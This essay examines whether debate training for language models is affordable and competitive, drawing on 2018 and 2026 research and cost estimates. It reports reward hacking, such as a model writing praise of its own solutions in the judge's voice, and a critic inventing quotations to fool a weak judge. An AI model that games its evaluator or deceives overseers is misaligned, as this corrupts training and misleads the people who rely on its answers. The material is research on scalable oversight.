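# Can AI developers afford to train models by debate, and would any adopt it alone?

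## What is debate training, and what would make it competitive?

In debate training, an AI model answers a question, an opponent attacks the answer, and a judge's verdict on the exchange sets the reward for both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way to supervise models on tasks too hard for a person to check. For years, most experiments had people or already trained models argue, with no training involved. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then trained a large Google DeepMind model by debate on competition mathematics, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

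A developer who adopted debate would be replacing or supplementing cheaper training methods that already work tolerably well, so the cost of debate depends on what those methods are.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

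In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the number comes from people, at one remove. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the case of a user who asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of such choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

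P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The annotator is equally likely to pick either answer if their scores are equal, and picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time if the scores differ by 2. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

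Human annotation is expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotators with another AI model, which can either compare pairs of answers or grade each answer directly. Kenton and colleagues used direct grading. A smaller model, which stayed unchanged throughout, read each solution to a mathematics problem and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes.

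Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no judge. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Such a check is hard to beat where it exists, but it covers only a small part of what people want from a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even a coding agent should write code that is maintainable as well as able to pass tests. They call tasks that no automatic check can grade "fuzzy", and include writing quality and open-ended research among them. Fuzzy tasks have to be graded by a human or model judge, which will sometimes make mistakes.

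Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the task better. Suppose annotators slightly prefer longer answers. The reward model learns this preference, the language model learns to pad, and scores rise while the answers get worse. A judge that is right on average offers little protection because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training pushes the model towards the answers that the judge overrates, including kinds of answer absent from the reward model's training data.

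In the RLAIF run that Kenton and colleagues used as their baseline, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers rose early and then fell. The model began inserting commentary in the judge's voice, declaring its own solution sound. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

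### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues described a game between two copies of a model. Both see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. Neither is assigned a false position to defend. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater can gain only what the other loses.

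"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, the one on which each debater expects to win, rather than a full comparison of the two places or of every possible destination.

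Debate training rests on the hope that a judge who cannot check an answer can still check a dispute about it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2^20, roughly a million. A judge with pencil and paper cannot practically verify the total. But Alice must also give counts for the two halves of the range that add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until, after twenty splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge can then find out who was wrong by testing whether that number is prime and checking Alice's sums. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

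Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can carry out only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge grading single answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect real training to get that far. The proposal rests on a simpler claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that experiments must test whether this holds in a given setting.

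"AI Safety via Debate" included a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the classifier identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, each having committed beforehand to the digit it would argue for, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. It won 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the debate. Neither debater was trained, since a search algorithm chose the moves, and neither could fake a pixel, whereas a language model can make up much of the evidence it presents.

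Irving and colleagues listed many doubts about debate from the beginning. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Answering real questions often requires adding up many weak pieces of evidence, and a game that follows one line of argument is poorly suited to that. The theorem applies to perfect play, which no training run reaches.

### One question, trained two ways

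The 2026 experiments use a simpler version of the game. One copy of the model, the generator, proposes an answer, and a second copy, the critic, argues against it. The judge is a weaker AI model instead of a person. If the generator's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r.

A puzzle from Kenton and colleagues shows the difference this makes. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order from 1 to 9. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the letter on top. At lunch the secretary says letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon?

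The generator in the RLAIF run answered 128. It reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2^7 possibilities, and it assumed that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders rather than one, because letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or may already be finished. Summing over every possible pile gives 704 orders.

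Under RLAIF, the judge reads the solution, finds each step plausible and votes for it. If all eight votes favor the solution, it receives a reward of 1, the most that a careful derivation of 704 could have received. Training then makes similar answers more likely, including both the shortcut about letter 9 and chatty lines such as "Easy win."

The RLAIF run had no critic, but if it had included one, the exchange might have continued as follows. The critic reads the solution and writes that letter 9 may already have been typed, and that the count omits those orders. The judge can check this without solving the puzzle, by rereading the question and seeing that nothing in it rules the case out. If six of the eight votes now go against the solution, the generator gets a reward of 0.25 and the critic gets 0.75. Training then makes the generator less likely to overlook letter 9 and the critic more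 likely to look for similar omissions. If the generator had answered 704 and all eight votes had still favored the solution after the critique, the critic's reward would have been zero.

Some real critiques were this good. In one debate run, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression by plugging in a boundary value. The critic objected, in fewer than a hundred words, that the variables can never reach that value, because the cubic equation they must satisfy would then have a single real root instead of three. The judge worked through the algebra at length and ruled against the generator.

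The set-up somewhat weakens debate's theoretical advantage. The judge is told to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a judge who accepts that a step is flawed may still have to work out whether the answer is correct, which can mean solving the problem themselves.

### A way of training, and not a product feature

In these exchanges, everything after the generator's solution happens only during training. Irving and colleagues noted that a finished system can stop once it has stated its answer, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first response at deployment. A user of a debate-trained chatbot would therefore see an ordinary answer, unlike in products and experiments where several chatbots argue over each request before replying.

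It also explains why Brown-Cohen and Kenton are content for the critic to lie. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, and its honesty matters little to them so long as the pressure makes the generator's first answer correct. A developer therefore pays for the critic and the judge during training, but need not pay for them again each time a customer asks a question.

### Alignment tax and competitiveness

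The *alignment tax* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish, defines the term as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. That cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to annotators. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one fit to release. Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the baseline. If it must always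 write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

The tax on a safety method can be negative, meaning that the method also makes the product better. On average, people preferred answers from the smallest version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which had no such training, even though the former had 1.3 billion parameters and the latter 175 billion. Developers need no persuading to adopt a method with a negative tax, so whether debate's tax is positive or negative matters as much as its size.

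*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) instead divides competitiveness into training and performance. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing all of that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI for. The training definition is lenient, because a method could meet it while using up most of a company's lead. It also doesn't address companies that have no lead.

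Hubinger applied both tests to a more elaborate form of debate, in which the debaters can also question earlier versions of each other and inspect each other's internal workings. The evidence on training was encouraging, since models had mastered Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves. But those games can be scored automatically, while debate needed a human judge, which limits how many rounds a developer can run. Hubinger suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, at some risk to safety. The AI judge in the 2026 experiments removes the same bottleneck but introduces the judging errors that debate is meant to contain. On performance, Hubinger could cite only a theoretical result that, with such questioning allowed, sufficiently strong debaters can in principle convince a limited judge of the answer to an even wider class of problems than PSPACE. Hubinger conceded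 that this might make very little difference in practice.

Irving and colleagues had already warned in their 2018 paper that a model may need extra capacity to play the debate game, beyond what it needs to know the answer. If so, they wrote, models trained by debate will be weaker than models trained in other ways, and debate is "less likely to be used". They offered some replies, including that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, but they had no language model on which to test them.

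Kenton and colleagues used RLAIF as their baseline for debate, so we have to infer from their figures how debate would compare for a developer who now trains on human preferences.

Debate training could put a developer at a disadvantage in three ways. The finished model may be less capable. Training may take more computing, engineering and human attention. The model may also be more expensive to run, for instance if practice against an opponent teaches it to write long, defensive answers. A company that adopts debate alone would bear any of these disadvantages while its rivals could still use cheaper training methods, and it is not obvious which companies would accept that.

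## Does debate training produce a weaker or a stronger model?

Irving and colleagues hoped that debate-trained models would end up about as strong as models trained with no safety measures. They worried that defending answers and attacking other answers would use up capacity that a model needs for the question itself, and they offered three replies to this worry.

Training a model directly on answers may be harder than it seems. Many reinforcement learning methods already use a second network to predict how well the model will do, which makes the training signal less noisy. Developers discard this network after training. A debate critic could similarly help during training and then be discarded.

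Arguing against oneself may also be a good way to think. Irving and colleagues considered it plausible that a strong enough model would look for objections to its own answers even if nobody trained it to, in which case training it to debate would have little downside.

The remaining reply was that people may not want answers that nobody can explain. A model trained without debate might be stronger but less trustworthy, and a strong debate-trained model would still bring most of the benefit if the wait for it was acceptable. On this view, debate may reduce performance somewhat, but the loss is worth accepting. A company may disagree if its rival will release the stronger model anyway.

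Early attempts to train language models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report an improvement. But its debaters argued over two-option reading-comprehension questions and had to defend the wrong option half the time, so the experiment could not show whether they had become better at answering questions.

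### A test on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers themselves. One model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers trained on a random half of the problems and tested on the other half.

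The judge got 66.7% of the unseen problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model better at math than itself. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who uses an older model to train its successor.

Both debaters reasoned privately before writing anything, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. Every problem had a known answer. The RLVR run used these answers for training, but in the RLAIF and debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure the model's performance.

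| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate beat RLAIF by about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues express this as a share of the distance between RLAIF and RLVR, which they treat as a rough ceiling for any method that relies on the judge:

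(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The share of wrong answers fell from 27.4% to 25.3%. Training on the true answers (RLVR) would have lowered it to 22.7%, so the gain closed about 45% of the gap. That percentage is less certain than the two-point drop because the RLVR figure comes from a single run. If RLVR's true peak accuracy were at the lower end of its interval, the same gain would close about two-thirds of the gap.

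Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate truly has the higher peak, but warned that this figure is overconfident. The model attempted each problem several times, and the calculation counted every attempt as a separate piece of evidence, even though attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Ten failures on one very hard problem, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

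The four debate runs also differed in setup. Three used different word limits for the critique, and the fourth used a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them after checking that they behaved alike. The pooled answers came from the stretch of each run where accuracy looked best. Debate stayed near its best for longer, so it had more chances to produce a lucky stretch, which could slightly inflate its measured accuracy. The advantage probably exists, but seven runs of one model on one set of problems give little basis for estimating its size.

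Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with other models and easier problems. Debate again raised the generator's accuracy, even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues put less weight on this gain because they suspect the problems were so easy that the experimenters had to handicap their model by cutting short its private reasoning.

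### Staying at the peak

The table compares each method at the point in training when it was most accurate, which can only be identified with an answer key. A developer training on a fuzzy task has no answer key and sees only the reward. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so the training curves would not have shown the developer when to stop. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so stopping late did little harm.

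Kenton and colleagues regard this as more important in practice than the higher peak, and they are probably right. A developer who trained past the RLAIF peak would end up with a model that scores below 72.6%. Developers can partly guard against this by having experts grade a sample of answers periodically and stopping training when the grades drop, but that takes expert time and only works on tasks that experts can grade.

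The reason for the steadier accuracy seems to lie with the judge. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well its verdicts matched the truth with a statistic called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

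The percentage of correct verdicts would hide much of the damage, because a judge that accepts everything scores well when most solutions are right. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A careful judge accepts 63 of those and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones, so 84% of its verdicts are correct and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. After the generator has learned to fool it, the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and rejects only three of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are still 72% correct, but its MCC has dropped to 0.20, and they give the generator almost no information about which solutions are wrong.

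Under RLAIF the judge's MCC fell steadily. Under debate it held up for much longer.

Another result suggests why a model comes to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated the runs with a fifth of the training problems. RLVR then did noticeably worse on unseen problems, while the rewards that the RLAIF model earned from the judge carried over much better. A trick that works on the judge works on nearly every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. Even a modest number of questions on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore teach a model habits that it uses everywhere.

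### Weaker judges and hostile instructions

The mathematics judge could solve two in three problems. To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than fifty words. They then compared RLAIF with two forms of debate, one that ended after the critique and one that let the generator reply.

The handicapped judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest when the generator could reply to the critique, less long with a critique alone, and least long with no critic. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the handicapped judge trained a generator nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with a critique alone. In preliminary trials, the reply did not help the standard judge.

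In the transcripts of debates before the handicapped judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator answered in capital letters and made its own accusations. The solutions still improved, and only they matter for the finished product.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found no benefit from rebuttals in tests on code, logic and mathematics. The tests involved no training, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. Rebuttals may not have helped here because a critic that has not learned to bluff makes fewer misleading claims that need correcting.

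Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give a convincing but wrong final answer. Early in training it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual, but with the standard judge it rose to roughly the normal peak under both RLAIF and debate, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This shows that the reward can override an instruction in the prompt. A model that had acquired a hidden aim through training would be a harder test, which they left for future work.

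### What held debate back

Debate still finished 2.6 points below RLVR, and Kenton and colleagues say they do not know why it levelled off there.

One possible explanation is the concern about capacity raised in 2018. The generator and critic shared one set of weights, so learning to attack solutions could have interfered with learning to write them, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Sharing weights also weakens the comparison with scaffolding, because a developer can discard a separate critic without losing anything, while a critic that shares the generator's weights may already have used some of the finished model's capacity.

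The judge may also be part of the problem. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for moving the judge towards the correct answer. Evidently the critic could learn to recognise wrong answers but had difficulty convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its initial verdict.

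No published run shows whether the judge or the shared weights are the main obstacle. If it is the judge, a better one would narrow the gap with RLVR, but if it is the shared weights, a developer would need a larger model or two separate ones.

These results partly support Irving and colleagues' claim that direct training may be harder. On these problems, training directly on a fallible judge's verdicts did worse than debate, but training directly on the true answers did better. The results don't settle their claim about adversarial reflection. Kenton and colleagues think debate reached a higher peak because the judge stayed reliable, which let the model keep learning mathematics for longer. If so, the generator may have learned nothing from practising criticism. A cleaner test would be to reward the generator using the true answers, also train the same model as a critic, and check whether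 it beats RLVR alone.

### Would it beat human preferences?

A company mainly needs to know how debate compares with the training it already uses, which often includes RLHF. Apparently nobody has published a training run comparing the two.

Kenton and colleagues tested a format similar to RLHF. They showed the AI judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge graded solutions one at a time, even though seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one might be expected to make the mistake easier to spot. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and comparing solutions trained the model towards those preferences more efficiently.

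This was a preliminary trial that set aside no unseen problems for measurement. It also differs from RLHF, in which the reward model scores answers one at a time. An AI judge that chooses between new pairs of answers throughout training may have quite different weaknesses.

There is reason to expect some of debate's advantage over the RLAIF baseline to carry over to RLHF. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws, and a reward model fitted to human choices is also a fixed source. But a developer using RLHF can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model when it starts to go wrong. The RLAIF baseline was not corrected in this way, so debate's advantage over a well-maintained RLHF system might be smaller.

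Researchers have compared debate with "consultancy", a rough substitute for RLHF, without training any models. Julian Michael describes consultancy in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A single expert is assigned an answer to defend, which is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe the expert. This comparison is harsh on RLHF, since models trained with it do not set out to defend a wrong answer half the time.

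*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, using both humans and weaker language models as judges. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% before the arguments to 57.6% after them, while consultancy produced no such improvement. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. The weaker language models gained little from debate in most settings and sometimes became less accurate.

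The human results need not conflict with the mathematics experiment, in which debate helped a weaker AI judge, because the two measure different things. A judge may gain little from debate at first and still benefit later, when a model trained without a critic would have learned to exploit the judge. The human results leave open whether people could supply the verdicts. As Kenton and colleagues point out in the blog post, a single attempt at a long agent task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and nobody can read that many fast enough for training.

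### The price of checkable answers

A model that has to satisfy a weaker judge may come to favour answers that are easy to check over correct ones. OpenAI had encountered this problem two years earlier with a related method.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large "prover" to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller "verifier" to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. They then trained the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it and repeated the cycle. Unlike debate, the game had no critic to point out mistakes, and it used the true answers throughout.

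For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover for correctness alone. It became more accurate but harder to follow, as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors checking these as they did checking solutions produced after less training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers.

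The prover-verifier game kept the solutions readable but improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness did, reaching about 60% rather than 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax".

Some of the tax seems to come from the competition for capacity that Irving and colleagues feared. The helpful prover's accuracy dipped towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues also suspected they had overstated the tax by using the same text as both the prover's working and its explanation. They proposed letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to write up the solution.

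Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained small open models for correctness and checkability separately. They first trained a solver for correctness, which reached 57.0% accuracy on a grade-school test. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. Accuracy after translation was 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the OpenAI method. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the OpenAI-style prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

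In the debate setup Kenton and colleagues used, the generator reasons in private and then writes a solution for the judge, which partly separates solving the problem from presenting the answer. That should limit the loss of accuracy, but presentation requirements can still reduce it. When Kenton and colleagues had an RLAIF generator write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster than in the ordinary RLAIF runs. They speculate that the formatting rules diverted capacity from the mathematics.

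These results give some support to the 2018 argument about answers that nobody can explain, since training for correctness alone produced solutions that people struggled to check. A buyer who only wants the right number has little reason to give up 20 points of accuracy for a readable derivation, but Kim and Lee's result suggests that the buyer may not have to give up that much.

### The argument from complexity theory

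All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Hubinger argued from theory that debate can, in principle, supervise almost any problem worth solving.

If debaters may cross-examine earlier copies of each other, the problems that debate can solve in theory form a class called NEXP. These are yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proof may be far too long to write down.

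Suppose a short rule determines which pairs of points are linked in a network of 2^100 points. Can someone colour every point red, green or blue so that no two linked points share a colour? A complete colouring would have about 10^30 entries, so a judge could never finish reading it.

In a debate, Alice claims that such a colouring exists. Bob picks two linked points and asks a separate copy of Alice for the colour of each. Neither copy knows about the other question, so Alice cannot adjust one answer to suit the other. In effect, she has committed to a complete list of colours without writing it down. If no valid colouring exists, every list contains a clash, and a strong enough Bob will ask about it. The judge only has to confirm that the two points are linked and that the colours match.

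Hubinger compared this with rival proposals for using models to help people supervise other models. Some of those proposals reach only NP, so he inferred that debate might produce significantly more useful systems.

The inference is weak for real models. In the example, Bob has to find one clash among 10^30 points, which no computer could do by searching. The theorem describes what a judge could supervise if the debaters could already solve the problem. It does not show that debate training will give them that ability, or do so sooner than another training method would.

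The debates in the mathematics experiment were also far simpler, with no cross-examination and, in most cases, just one solution and one critique. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, a two-move debate corresponds to questions of the form "is there an answer to which every objection fails?", a class only one step above NP.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a known judge and ignored that debate is a way of training. When they modelled the learning itself, they found cases where adversarial debate was not the best way to learn from a judge. They also showed that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns, and the judge in the mathematics experiment gave far more than a few.

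### Tasks without an answer key

RLVR produced the most accurate model in the mathematics experiment, and a company that has correct answers for a task will use them for training. The commercial case for debate therefore depends on fuzzy tasks, which lack such answers and which Kenton and colleagues did not test.

The market for such tasks is large and includes some work that looks checkable. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that automatic checks leave much of an output's quality unconstrained. Its proposed method keeps the automatic reward and adds another, which the model earns by producing work that a second network cannot tell from human examples. This is also adversarial training, but it doesn't involve making or judging arguments.

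For wholly open-ended tasks, debate would have to beat a more careful form of RLAIF than the one in the mathematics experiment. As *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes it, developers write a list of criteria for each request and give each one a weight. An AI judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

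Faults can carry negative weights. For example, a briefing note might earn 3 points for answering the question, 2 for citing evidence and −2 for containing an invented fact. A note that does all three scores (3 + 2 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Breaking the judgement into small questions gives the judge some of the help that a critic would otherwise provide, though a critic might still notice a fault that nobody listed.

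*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) may be the closest thing to a test of debate on fuzzy tasks. It trains a critic alongside the model whose writing it criticises. The critic is rewarded for comments that are valid, specific and used by the writer, and the writer learns from its revisions. But the two collaborate, and the critic gains nothing when the writer loses, so the method lacks the opposition that is supposed to protect the judge in debate.

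It is hard to predict from the mathematics results how debate would do on fuzzy tasks. Debate helped most when the judge was weak and when nobody could see the peak, and both conditions are common in such tasks. But a judge can usually verify a mathematical objection, such as whether a cubic has three real roots, and may not be able to verify an objection to the tone of an essay or the promise of a research plan. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on fuzzy tasks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the same difficulty for human judges, since exposing a flaw achieves nothing unless the judge recognises it as one.

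Even measuring whether debate training worked would be difficult. In a blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, as the ground truth. That would catch a model that had learned only to exploit the small judge's weaknesses. But if the powerful judge shared some of those weaknesses, it would rate a persuasive model as a good one, so a convincing trial would also need people with the expertise and time to grade a sample of the work themselves.

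## How much does debate add to the cost of training?

A developer who trains by debate pays to train a critic as well as a generator, and the two learn more slowly together than a generator learns alone. Kenton and colleagues kept the two-player training stable by cutting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, by three quarters. About half of each batch of samples trained the critic, leaving only the other half to improve the solutions. For both reasons, debate took more steps than reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to reach its peak accuracy.

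Using separate models for the generator and critic would keep them from interfering with each other's learning, as they may have done when they shared weights. But it would double the memory needed, so the developer would need enough chips to hold both models. The amount of arithmetic would not double, because each sample would still pass through only one model. Debate also complicates the software and makes reinforcement learning harder in general.

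Kenton and colleagues report progress as a percentage of a training run, but don't give the run's total calculations, chip-hours or dollar cost. They do explain how they produced their training samples, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### What a training sample costs

For each mathematics problem, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random and trains the model on that turn only. If it picks the solution, the generator writes several solutions, the critic replies once to each, and the judge rules on every exchange. The model learns from the solutions, and the critiques are used only to reach a verdict. If the program picks the critique, the generator writes one solution, the critic writes several critiques of it, and the model learns from the critiques.

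The following illustration assumes that writing one solution or one critique costs g and that judging costs almost nothing. Nobody has measured the result.

- A generator sample costs 2g, for a solution and the critique that tests it.
- A critic sample costs about g, for a critique and a small share of the one solution that all the critiques address.
- A batch with equal numbers of each costs (2g + g)/2 = 1.5g per sample.

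An RLAIF run that trains on N solutions costs Ng. To train on the same number of solutions, a debate run needs 2N samples, because half of them go to the critic. It therefore costs 2N × 1.5g = 3Ng, or three times as much. Counting the shared solutions raises this only slightly, to 3.125 times as much if the critic writes eight critiques of each one.

The multiplier depends heavily on the length of the critic's work. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words, much less than a typical worked solution, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning beforehand. If a critique costs half as much as a solution, the multiplier drops from three to two.

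Judging may also be expensive. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and early in the RLAIF run each vote came with an assessment of about 3,000 words. That adds up to about 24,000 words of judging for one solution, although a smaller model wrote them.

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the computing in reinforcement learning into writing samples, updating the model and evaluating the results. Applying that division to debate lowers the estimate. Debate triples the writing, but it only doubles the updates and the verdicts, since each generator sample brings one critic sample with it. If writing takes up a share w of the baseline's computing, the multiplier is

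k = 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

If a developer spends 60% of the baseline's computing on writing, debate would take 2.6 times as much computing as the baseline. On these assumptions, three times the baseline is the upper end of the range.

Longer debates are much more expensive. If the generator may reply to the critique, a solution sample requires three pieces of writing, a critique sample two and a reply sample one, for a total of six. With t turns the total is t(t + 1)/2, so a ten-turn debate would cost 55 times as much as the baseline for the same number of opening solutions. Adding the reply that rescued the handicapped judge in the mathematics experiment would therefore roughly double the cost of debate. A developer with a weak judge might do better to buy a stronger one. Wilhelm treats this as a general problem, because on a fixed budget, money spent on better feedback can't be spent on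 a larger model, more samples or longer training.

A different sampling scheme could make debate cheaper. Radhakrishnan described one in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question without seeing each other's arguments, and the model trained on both. If the generator and critic could both learn from each exchange in the same way, the multiplier would be two instead of three.

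The extra writing is probably worthwhile because the training algorithm can compare several critiques of the same solution. A critique of a flawless solution is likely to lose however well the critic writes it, so a low reward may reflect the solution more than the critique.

None of these figures includes the slowdown from the lower learning rate. If a quarter of the learning rate meant a quarter of the progress from each sample, debate would cost 12 times as much as RLAIF. Learning rarely slows in such exact proportion, and the better measure is how long each run took to reach its peak. With batches of equal size, a debate step costs 1.5 times as much as an RLAIF step, so

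cost ratio = 1.5 × (debate steps to peak / RLAIF steps to peak)

Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training. If RLAIF peaked at 20%, debate cost three times as much to reach its peak, and if RLAIF peaked at 10%, six times as much. Debate would have cost 12 times as much only if RLAIF had peaked within the first 5% of the run.

The extra money buys the developer higher accuracy than the RLAIF baseline would have reached even with three times as much training, because RLAIF's accuracy peaked and then fell. The realistic alternative to debate is to stop RLAIF early and spend the savings elsewhere, for instance on a larger model.

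### From reinforcement learning to the whole training budget

Tripling the cost of reinforcement learning does not triple the cost of a model, because developers also pay for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Let r be reinforcement learning's share of all training compute, q the share of that reinforcement learning which the developer runs as debate, and k the multiplier. The part that becomes debate is rq of the original budget, and its cost rises to rqk. Everything else stays the same, so

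total cost ratio = (1 − rq) + rqk = 1 + rq(k − 1)

With k = 3, the results are as follows.

| Reinforcement learning's share of training (r) | Share of it run as debate (q) | Total cost compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
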